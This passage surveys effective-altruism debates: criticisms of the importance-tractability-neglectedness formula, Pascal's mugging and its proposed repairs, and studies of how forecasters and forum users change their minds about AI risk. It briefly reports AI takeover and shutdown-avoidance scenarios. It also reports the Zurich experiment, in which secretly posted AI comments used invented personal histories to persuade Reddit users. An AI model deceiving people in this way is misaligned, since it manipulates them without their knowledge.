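A problem may be neglected because experts have looked at it and given up. Many scientists think ageing is too hard to prevent, which partly explains why so few try. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons, and suggests asking why markets, governments and other charities haven't dealt with it. Its main answer is that some groups, such as future generations, get less concern than they deserve. This explains why their interests are neglected but doesn't show that any particular way of helping them will work.

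80,000 Hours also warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Malaria scores better than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. A later forum post described how a broader definition can also be used to make a problem look more pressing. Some readers of Thomas Kwa's work had adopted the rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by a factor of no more than 100. Suppose someone redefines a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes 100,000 more who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. Importance rises about 1,000-fold and neglectedness barely changes. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the project now looks ten times better, although the money will go to the same 100 people.

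The rule fails here because Kwa derived it under assumptions that include logarithmic returns, and if this project's funding were doubled, the extra money would not reach the war zone. The post recommended counting only the part of a problem that people can affect.

### Objections that changed a definition

In January 2016, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned on the forum that people were counting the same fact several times. They gave a neglected cause credit for being neglected, for still being important because nobody had solved it, and for being tractable because nobody had tried the best approaches. He recommended judging importance and tractability as if nobody were working on the problem.

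The ratios deal with this better than his advice did, because each one measures a separate step from dollars to good done. But they work only if tractability has a precise meaning. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced that solvability, which had been a qualitative score, would now mean the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. This openly narrowed a vague term and gave people a number they could dispute.

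The forum glossary post *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* redefines neglectedness less helpfully, as the good that one more person working on the problem would do. Under that definition a neglected problem can't be a bad one to work on, because "neglected" already means that work on it does a lot of good. This is monster-barring, as when Schläfli counted only solids that satisfied Euler's formula. The definition also makes importance and tractability redundant.

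Increasing returns required a larger change. One commenter pointed out that when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. In the first post of his series, crossposted to the forum from the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt had already noted that returns are not even roughly logarithmic if part of a task has a large and predictable cost.

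80,000 Hours still thinks that diminishing returns are normal and most likely logarithmic. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed in 2022 to replace neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work on a problem affects the value of further work. Leverage can cover constant or increasing returns. It is harder to use than neglectedness, because one can look up how much the world spends on a problem but has to estimate how returns change with spending.

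### Objections that led people to skip the formula

Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, objected that the formula rates problems, such as global poverty, while donors fund particular solutions, such as deworming tablets or a campaign for a specific law. He recommended using the formula for a first look at a cause and then estimating directly what more money would achieve. When he gave to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group, he looked at how much money it had already raised, how strong the evidence was, and whether new funding would achieve as much as past funding. He also objected that 80,000 Hours told readers to treat its rankings with so much caution that there was little point in having them.

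John Halstead, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, took this further in October 2019, arguing that anyone who can fill in the formula could have estimated cost-effectiveness without it. If we know how much of a problem would be solved by doubling spending on it, and how much the world already spends, we know roughly what an extra $1 million would do. He proposed a looser version, in which people compare each problem's importance with existing spending, then judge whether differences in factors such as political opposition and incentives are large enough to reverse the ranking. For important decisions, he wanted effective altruists to rely on direct estimates of cost-effectiveness.

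His best example was economic growth, which has no obvious point at which it is "solved", so nobody can say what share of the problem a policy would solve. The economist Lant Pritchett avoided this difficulty. He estimated that the world's economists cost about $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years, and that China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of extra output. If economists had achieved nothing in those 50 years except to raise the chance of that change by four percentage points, their work would have been worth $560 billion, or about $1.87 for each dollar spent. A well-regarded programme of direct help to poor families returned about $1.72. The comparison needs neither the size of the problem nor a measure of neglectedness, but it depends on the four points, which are a guess.

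One commenter defended the formula for cases such as technical AI safety, where they couldn't guess how much good $1,000 would do but felt somewhat more able to guess what doubling the number of researchers would achieve. Another replied that the second guess is no easier, since both require some idea of what solving the problem would cost. The defence seems right when people have watched a field grow and can picture it twice as large. If nobody can picture that, replacing one guess with separate guesses about importance, tractability and neglectedness makes the answer look better supported than it is.

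### "EA judo"

These objections changed or sometimes replaced the formula, but the critics all still wanted to do as much good as possible per dollar. In a long essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2022) calls this pattern "EA judo". If a critic shows that some charity, cause or formula is a poor way to do the most good, effective altruists can thank the critic and adopt the improvement, so the criticism strengthens their movement.

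Halstead's post fits the description well. Halstead argued that effective altruists relied far too much on one of their best-known tools, and proposed estimating the same quantity more carefully. Effective altruists have also paid for criticism through prize contests, and the EA Forum page lists a contest entry on whether people should still use the formula.

An effective altruist can reply that learning from criticism is a virtue. Nobody faults doctors for changing their prescriptions after a failed drug trial instead of giving up medicine. In Lakatos's terms, the aim of doing the most good is the hard core and the formula is part of the protective belt. This reply works for criticism of methods, but it doesn't show that the aim is right, because a movement could revise its methods after every criticism and still pursue a mistaken aim.

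Effective altruists cannot answer every objection with a better estimate. Someone who thinks we owe more to our own families and neighbours than to strangers, or that no single scale can compare a child's life with an animal's suffering, rejects the quantity that the formula measures. Dickens refused to discuss such views, saying in a footnote that caring about things other than consequences is "incorrect and a major diversion". This suggests that the movement may be most open to the criticism that threatens it least.

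Nielsen discussed his criticisms with Ajeya Cotra, who had co-written the report on eliciting latent knowledge, in Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (August 2022). They talked about how much a few people and funders control the movement, and how constantly thinking about trade-offs affects its members. These criticisms are harder to absorb, because acting on them might mean changing who makes the decisions.

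### How organisations use it now

Coefficient Giving still chooses causes by the three criteria, which it treats as rough indicators of cost-effectiveness. But its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that over the past decade the organization has come to put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability. It found tractability hard to predict over several years. Its example is the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, which it funded early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. It also funds crowded causes if they are important enough and it can find good gaps to fill.

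Its recent examples still follow the formula closely. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis and gets about 100 times as much research funding. If the two were equally tractable, an extra dollar would do about 12 times as much good against tuberculosis as against cancer. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving launched a fund in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. If that money added to the earlier spending and returns are logarithmic, the fund's last dollar that year did about a quarter as much good as its first.

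For its work on global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving combines the three criteria with a second rule, which is to move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. An article about this work, summarised by Coefficient Giving, calls this equalizing marginal philanthropic returns. Under logarithmic returns, the last dollar does equal good when total spending on each cause is proportional to its importance times its tractability. Neglectedness then measures how far spending on a cause falls below that level. Coefficient Giving investigates promising causes in more depth before committing to them, and enters one only if it finds enough grants that meet its bar for cost-effectiveness. It uses the formula to choose what to investigate and direct estimates to choose what to fund, which is close to what Dickens and Halstead recommended.

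80,000 Hours still publishes the formula and its scoring tables, though it warns that its yardsticks for importance are not fully up to date. Its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives career-seekers a simpler version. The scores imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, which 80,000 Hours does not believe. It requires a lead of at least four points, a factor of 100, before it is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another, and it treats a lead of three points, a factor of about 30, as a close call.

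## Pascal's mugging and the repairs to expected value

Dickens and Halstead wanted donors to estimate directly what their money would achieve. Such an estimate is usually an expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Choosing the option with the highest expected value works well for ordinary risks but leads to strange decisions when a probability is tiny and the value at stake is enormous.

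### Two muggers

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. You will surely think the stranger is lying, but maximizing expected value still means paying him unless the probability that he is telling the truth is almost as small as 1 in 3^^^^3.

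The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky thought that argument was easy to dismiss, since one can imagine any number of gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven, and their infinite rewards cancel out. The mugger's threat is finite, so this reply doesn't work against it.

Yudkowsky's target was a formal version of Occam's razor, which sets probabilities by halving the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. This rule can handle a threat against 10^100 people, because a full description of the mugger's powers might well take 332 bits, which would give the hypothesis a starting probability of about 10^−100. But changing 10^100 to 3^^^^3 takes only a few more symbols, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability falls. A person would dismiss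 the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to maximize expected value with these probabilities would not. He had no solution and asked his readers for one.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) rewrote the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he expects to gain 100 days and give up one, and he hands over the wallet.

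When they discussed money, Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying 100 livres and a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. If he had also assigned lower probabilities to larger promises of happy days, the mugger could not have learned the odds first and then chosen a promise large enough to beat them. Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the problem, because he himself would readily give a stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers.

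Some early commenters thought the threat cancelled out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill people because you paid as because you refused. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky later added that the two probabilities would have to match exactly, because with so many lives at stake, even the slightest difference would determine whether you should pay.

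### Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested in a comment that whether a vast number of people get hurt probably has little to do with what a random person claims they can do. This became known as the leverage penalty, under which your probability, before seeing evidence, of controlling the fate of N people is at most about 1/N. If one person in a world of a million controls what happens to everyone, a randomly chosen person has a one-in-a-million chance of being that person. The expected number of people affected is then at most about N × 1/N = 1, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating.

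Yudkowsky tested this repair in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) and tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. The Muggle, who applies the repair, still refuses, because the prior probability was one in a googolplex and nobody can take in enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome that. A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and people alive today could prevent that by destroying civilisation, so the Muggle has to reject the equations too. This second counterexample is more damaging because nobody is making an extravagant offer and the evidence is ordinary science.

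Yudkowsky then found a partial repair. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion/N, so the offer has an expected value of a billion lives, and the Muggle pays. The decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. But the Muggle pays while still almost certain that the mugger is lying, which Yudkowsky found suspicious. He wrote that he himself would decide that his original probability had been wrong. He admitted that this is logically incoherent but defended it as sensible for anyone who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance.

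The penalty also has to be combined with the older complexity penalty. Otherwise a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one expected life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives adds another, and the total grows without limit.

One commenter pointed out that bystanders who see the same hole in the sky have no power over the outcome, so the penalty doesn't apply to them and they can believe the mugger, even though the person he is talking to can't. Another commenter imagined a threat to torture one person for an astronomical number of years, which the penalty doesn't cover because few people are involved. A reply extended the penalty to centuries of life, which handles that threat but not the problem with the bystanders.

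Hanson's reason for the penalty does not depend on the mugger, so the penalty is better than an exception made only to avoid paying. Hanson agreed that it seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to find more scenarios that would upset it. Yudkowsky originally called the problem "semi-open" in his post and later changed this to "wide-open".

### Limiting value or ignoring small probabilities

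Another repair keeps the probabilities unchanged but limits how much value any outcome can have. If no outcome can be worth more than a million times as much as five dollars, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome is worth less than five dollars. Several commenters preferred this approach, called bounded utility, because it is mathematically simple and seems to describe how people feel about large numbers.

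As an illustration, one person proposed that a world with n people living good lives has a value of 1 − 1/n², and that an empty world has a value of 0. Another replied with the counterexample that ten people for certain are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3^^^3 people is worth only about 0.9. Someone with these values would give up almost all of the 3^^^3 people to avoid a 10% risk of losing everyone. Defenders can choose a function that flattens out later, or one that also counts the share of all possible good that people achieve. Either change moves the problem to larger numbers, but as long as value has a limit, a world whose value is close enough to that limit is too good to risk for a vastly better one.

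One could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and each car journey has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. Every driver may then ignore the risk, even though a country whose drivers make a billion journeys a year should expect 100 deaths. Judging all the journeys together helps, but it requires deciding which choices belong together. Belrose and Pope made a similar complaint about the principle of indifference.

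### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky wanted to correct the estimates that people put into the rule. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected to donors who took a rough estimate at face value because it was as likely to be too low as too high. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the restaurants scores of 4.70 and 3.97.

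His formal version starts from a prior for how much good an action does, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combines this prior with an estimate that has its own standard error. The adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). If the estimate is 10 and its standard error is also 10, the prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/100. The result is (10 × 1/100) ÷ (1 + 1/100) = 10/101, or about 0.1. If the standard error were 1, the result would be 5.

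An estimate of X with a standard error of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1), so large claims count for less than small ones. Karnofsky thought this solved the mugging, because the estimated harm is more uncertain when a threat involves more people. But this works only if the standard error grows quickly enough with the size of the claim.

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error equals the claim | Adjusted value if the error stays at 10 |
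|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 |

The method also depends on the shape of the prior. Karnofsky used a bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) points out that this makes an action ten standard deviations better than average about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. The mugger's offer does not fit a bell curve, because he will almost certainly deliver nothing and otherwise deliver everything. If the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion however much he promises, a promise of 10^15 has an expected value of 1,000, and a larger promise has a higher one. The adjustment therefore blocks the mugging only if the prior already makes huge effects practically impossible. Someone with a prior that strict would reject good evidence, as the Muggle does.

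Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charitable group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust rough estimates. But he thought the mugger's case required a different distribution, and he noted that Karnofsky's argument was compatible with maximizing expected value, as long as people calculated it correctly.

Karnofsky later replied to his critics that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, so it did not make any particular event extremely unlikely. Someone who helps a child, for example, may also have a small chance of affecting the distant future. His original post partly supports this reading. Its passage about the mugger refers to the value of "your actions", but elsewhere the post applies the method to the cost-effectiveness of charities. The reply still gives no reason to expect the values of actions to follow a bell curve.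 Karnofsky had written in 2011 that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal argument and would probably keep his objection even if the argument failed, so showing that the formula was wrong would not be enough to refute his view.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

By 2013, people on LessWrong had proposed several repairs, each with unwelcome consequences. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) showed why they should have expected those consequences.

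You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and the chance of getting it 0.1% smaller, so each seems clearly worth making. After 693 trades, your chance has fallen below one half. After 50,000, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

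Expected value recommends every trade, because each multiplies it by 9.99. But the paradox does not depend on that rule. Suppose that some increase in the prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Then one can build a chain of improvements from any certain prize down to any probability, however small. If "better than" is transitive, the long shot at the end of the chain must be better than the certain prize at the start. Every theory therefore has to accept one of three conclusions:

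| Type of theory | What it implies about the devil's offers | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | The last ticket is better than the first | It prefers an almost worthless-looking ticket to any guaranteed lifespan |
| Timid | At some point a slightly lower chance is not worth accepting for any prize, however large | It turns down enormous gains to avoid tiny risks |
| Non-transitive | Every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first | Its preferences can go round in a circle, like those that a money pump exploits |

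Unbounded expected value is reckless, while bounded utility and a threshold for small probabilities are both timid. The threshold also gives little protection here. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would still make 13,808 trades before refusing one, and would almost certainly die that night.

Few people want to give up transitivity. One commenter on Francis's *Paper summary*, which explains the result for forum readers, was willing to, and cited sets of dice in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. For example, die A can have the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B 1, 6 and 8, and die C 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Each die beats the next five times in nine. But all three average 5, so a player who only wants high numbers has no reason to prefer any of them.

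The leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment don't appear in the table because they change the probabilities people believe, and the devil's probabilities are given. A later forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, argued that changing beliefs is an advantage, because if every theory of choice has an ugly consequence, the most promising defence of refusing the mugger may be extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken. It accepted that people with such a prior might still take some long shots, and might meet evidence strong enough to overcome it.

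The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel drew a different lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. This exception-barring is a reasonable description of what most people do, but it is less useful to a donor, who needs to know how large a value has to be before the theory breaks down.

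Before Beckstead and Thomas's result, someone who found an absurd consequence of bounded utility could hope that another theory would avoid all such consequences. Now a critic who offers such a counterexample has to argue that the consequence is worse than those of the alternative theories.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for the reckless option, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. In the forum version, *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, a donor can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research into computers made of positronium, an exotic kind of matter. The research has a tiny chance of bringing arbitrarily many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson argues that funding it can be the better choice, because avoiding this conclusion has worse implications.

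One problem with bounding value is that decisions today can depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. Suppose the value of a world with x billion good lives is x/(x + 10), which can never exceed 1. You can add a billion good lives for certain or take a 36% chance of adding three billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option is better, because it adds 0.091 and the gamble adds 0.083. If 100 billion people have already lived good lives, the gamble is better, because it adds 0.00087 and the certain option adds 0.00082. You would therefore need to know how many people lived good lives in the past before choosing, even though neither option affects them.

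Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their preferences. They may even have to prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other after learning more, whatever they learned.

These are serious problems, but Beckstead and Thomas found comparable ones with accepting fanaticism. A reckless theory values even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager. It also has trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 if a coin's first tails comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Any prize you win is finite, so you should give it up for another try, and you know this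 before you start. Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism leads to serious difficulties, but not that accepting it leads to lesser ones, and Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe for many kinds of goods.

### Is preventing extinction a mugging?

Karnofsky's 2011 post mentioned people who thought that the best charities must be those working to prevent human extinction, because "any imaginable probability of success" would outweigh everything else. That argument has the same structure as the mugger's. According to a forum summary of Wilkinson's paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions.

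Yudkowsky has long replied that high stakes do not make a probability low. He regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" once people began applying it to any charity with a lot at stake. He also told people who work on extinction risks not to argue from tiny probabilities, because he thought there were better opportunities with moderate probabilities. The EA Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* compares work on these risks to voting, which many people consider worthwhile although one vote rarely decides an election.

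The probability of a disaster differs from the probability that a donor will prevent it, which complicates the reply. Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI within three years at 15%, which is not small. But he estimated that all of ARC's work might lower the risk of an AI takeover by only 0.4 percentage points. A donor who paid for a thousandth of that work would lower it by four in a million, if the benefit is proportional to the money. If a takeover killed everyone, the donation would still save an expected 32,000 or so of the 8 billion people now alive, before counting future generations. So the case does not require astronomical numbers, but it does depend on the 0.4 points, which are a guess of the kind that Karnofsky wanted people to shrink.

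The probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact is also small, but it is estimated from the geological record rather than taken from a stranger's promise. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* estimates that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the risk in any century is about one in a million. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million on a survey that ruled out an imminent impact of that size. With 10 billion people at risk, that comes to $10,000 for each life saved in expectation. The post estimates that international aid saves a life for about $1,000, so the survey was competitive if humanity's whole future matters ten times as much as everyone alive today. Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment does not rule out extinction charities that can make a strong case for their likely impact.

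Some arguments for reducing extinction risk do rely on very small probabilities. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. This follows if the future could contain 10^16 people, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 100 million. The example of voting doesn't address the doubt that anyone could detect or even estimate so small a change.

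In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour gives the mugger a similar argument. The mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint of beer, without claiming any magic powers. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. Pointing out that the main extinction risks are fairly likely does not answer his argument.

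## How often forum discussion changes minds

The disputes over coherence, scheming and Pascal's mugging left long records because many people found them worth arguing about, so they aren't evidence of how often an ordinary exchange changes anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers have to record people's beliefs before and after a discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done this twice with people who disagree about AI risk.

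### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had strong records on short-term questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. They first gave private forecasts, then discussed them in teams on an online platform. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

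The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. The largest disagreement was about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%.

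The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. The superforecasters had moved away from the experts. Karger put little weight on the change because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final expert median may partly reflect who stayed.

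Karger watched some of the arguments live. An expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one person's opinion, and the discussion would stall. Other exchanges went better, usually because someone pointed out a specific fact that another person had forgotten. Participants who commented on the results mostly blamed the format. One had often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of the question.

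A separate survey of the public suggests that people can change their probability estimates without changing their beliefs. Respondents first gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. After the researchers showed them a list of known small probabilities, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up survey with the lowest probabilities removed, several people chose the lowest one left. Nobody had argued with them about AI. The researchers had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who may be harder to sway.

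By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which might have given one group a reason to defer to the other. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and the experts 24.6%. The experts had also expected faster progress in clean energy, but there it made them less accurate. They had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

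*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where they would not soon be proven wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would forecast the same way. Their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without some bias.

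### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. The group consisted of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and find questions whose answers would change their minds.

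| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |
| People who raised it | 5, and one who corrected a typing error | 0 |

Existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group's shift had no consistent direction. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, which they had learned from the news rather than from the sceptics. Another said they now better understood how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

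Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side itself did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence and allow that deeper understanding might take longer.

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might settle the matter by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said they would respond to a demonstration like this, although theoretical arguments had not persuaded them.

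The sceptics also had a mathematical reason not to expect their estimates to change much. A consistent person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Karger described one warning sign that the sceptics thought was about 1% likely and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If it doesn't appear, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. A sceptic can therefore be quite open to evidence and still expect to believe almost the same thing in 2030.

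The two groups agreed more about the distant future than their estimates for 2100 suggest:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
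| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Much of the disagreement was thus about timing, and it came from different ideas about what normally happens. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans reached their continents. The concerned group also had more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Repairing one step would do little to persuade someone who distrusts the whole type of argument.

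People who disagree about probabilities can still agree about what to do. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 results with the institute, reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. A discussion meant to settle a decision may succeed even if nobody changes their estimate.

Academics who run experiments jointly with a rival report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One participant objected that "Scientists’ priors are not relevant for science!" These figures come from participants' recollections, not from measurements taken before and after the collaborations. The academics also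 had new data, whereas the forecasters mostly had each other's arguments.

### ChangeMyView

A much larger record exists on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Someone posts an opinion there, other users argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changed their view, even partly. Chenhao Tan and colleagues analysed more than two years of these discussions in *Winning Arguments* (2016). Users who replied early were more likely to earn a delta. Some back-and-forth with the poster also helped, but after five rounds a challenger had almost no chance. Successful replies tended to use different words from the original post, which suggests they raised new points. The wording of a post predicted only slightly better than chance whether its author would change their view.

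University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum, in an experiment that became public in 2025. In their draft results, about 3% of ordinary users' comments earned a delta, and the AI's comments earned one three to six times as often. Posters change their views more often than 3% suggests, because each post attracts many comments. Some of the AI's comments included invented personal histories, so a delta shows that a comment persuaded someone, but its argument may still have been poor.

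Rates among specialists are probably different, for several reasons. People come to ChangeMyView to have an opinion of their choosing challenged, and the forum's rules require them to be open to changing it. Most use pseudonyms and have published nothing on the subject, so they risk little by conceding. A researcher who has defended a view for ten years has probably already heard the obvious objections, while a casual poster may be hearing them for the first time. This difference would make specialists change their minds less often even if they were equally open-minded.

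### Paying for criticism

A contest can measure whether an organisation changed a number or moved money, which is more concrete than a stated change of mind. In its 2022 Change Our Mind contest, GiveWell asked for criticism of its cost-effectiveness estimates. It received 49 eligible entries and found 100 separate suggestions in them. It awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and paid $500 for each of the other entries.

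When GiveWell announced the contest winners, it expected one winning entry to change its estimate for a water chlorination programme by roughly 5–10%. It thought the contest might shift some money between programmes but probably wouldn't change which charities it recommended. The other winner, Noah Haber, argued that ranking programmes by their estimated value tends to favour the ones with the most uncertain estimates, since some of those look good by luck. GiveWell later began publishing checks that vary one assumption at a time, but it decided against Haber's proposal to base its choices on the overall uncertainty of each estimate.

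The criticism that inspired the contest had a larger effect. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the income gains from treating children for intestinal worms should fade over time, whereas GiveWell had assumed they stay constant. GiveWell expected this to lower its estimate for deworming by 10–30%, and thought it would have influenced $2–8 million in grants. GiveWell (2023), a list of that year's changes to its estimates, includes the adjustment among 20 made in April.

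Most of the 43 changes on the same list came from new data or from mistakes that GiveWell seems to have found itself rather than through the contest. For example, GiveWell had assumed that vaccination rates were the same across Nigeria. When it replaced this assumption with figures for each state, its estimates for a programme that pays families to vaccinate their children fell by 13–91% in all but one state. Several contest entries had criticised a malaria calculation that GiveWell already knew was badly structured and had corrected internally. Outside critics can help in such cases by showing which known problem to fix first.

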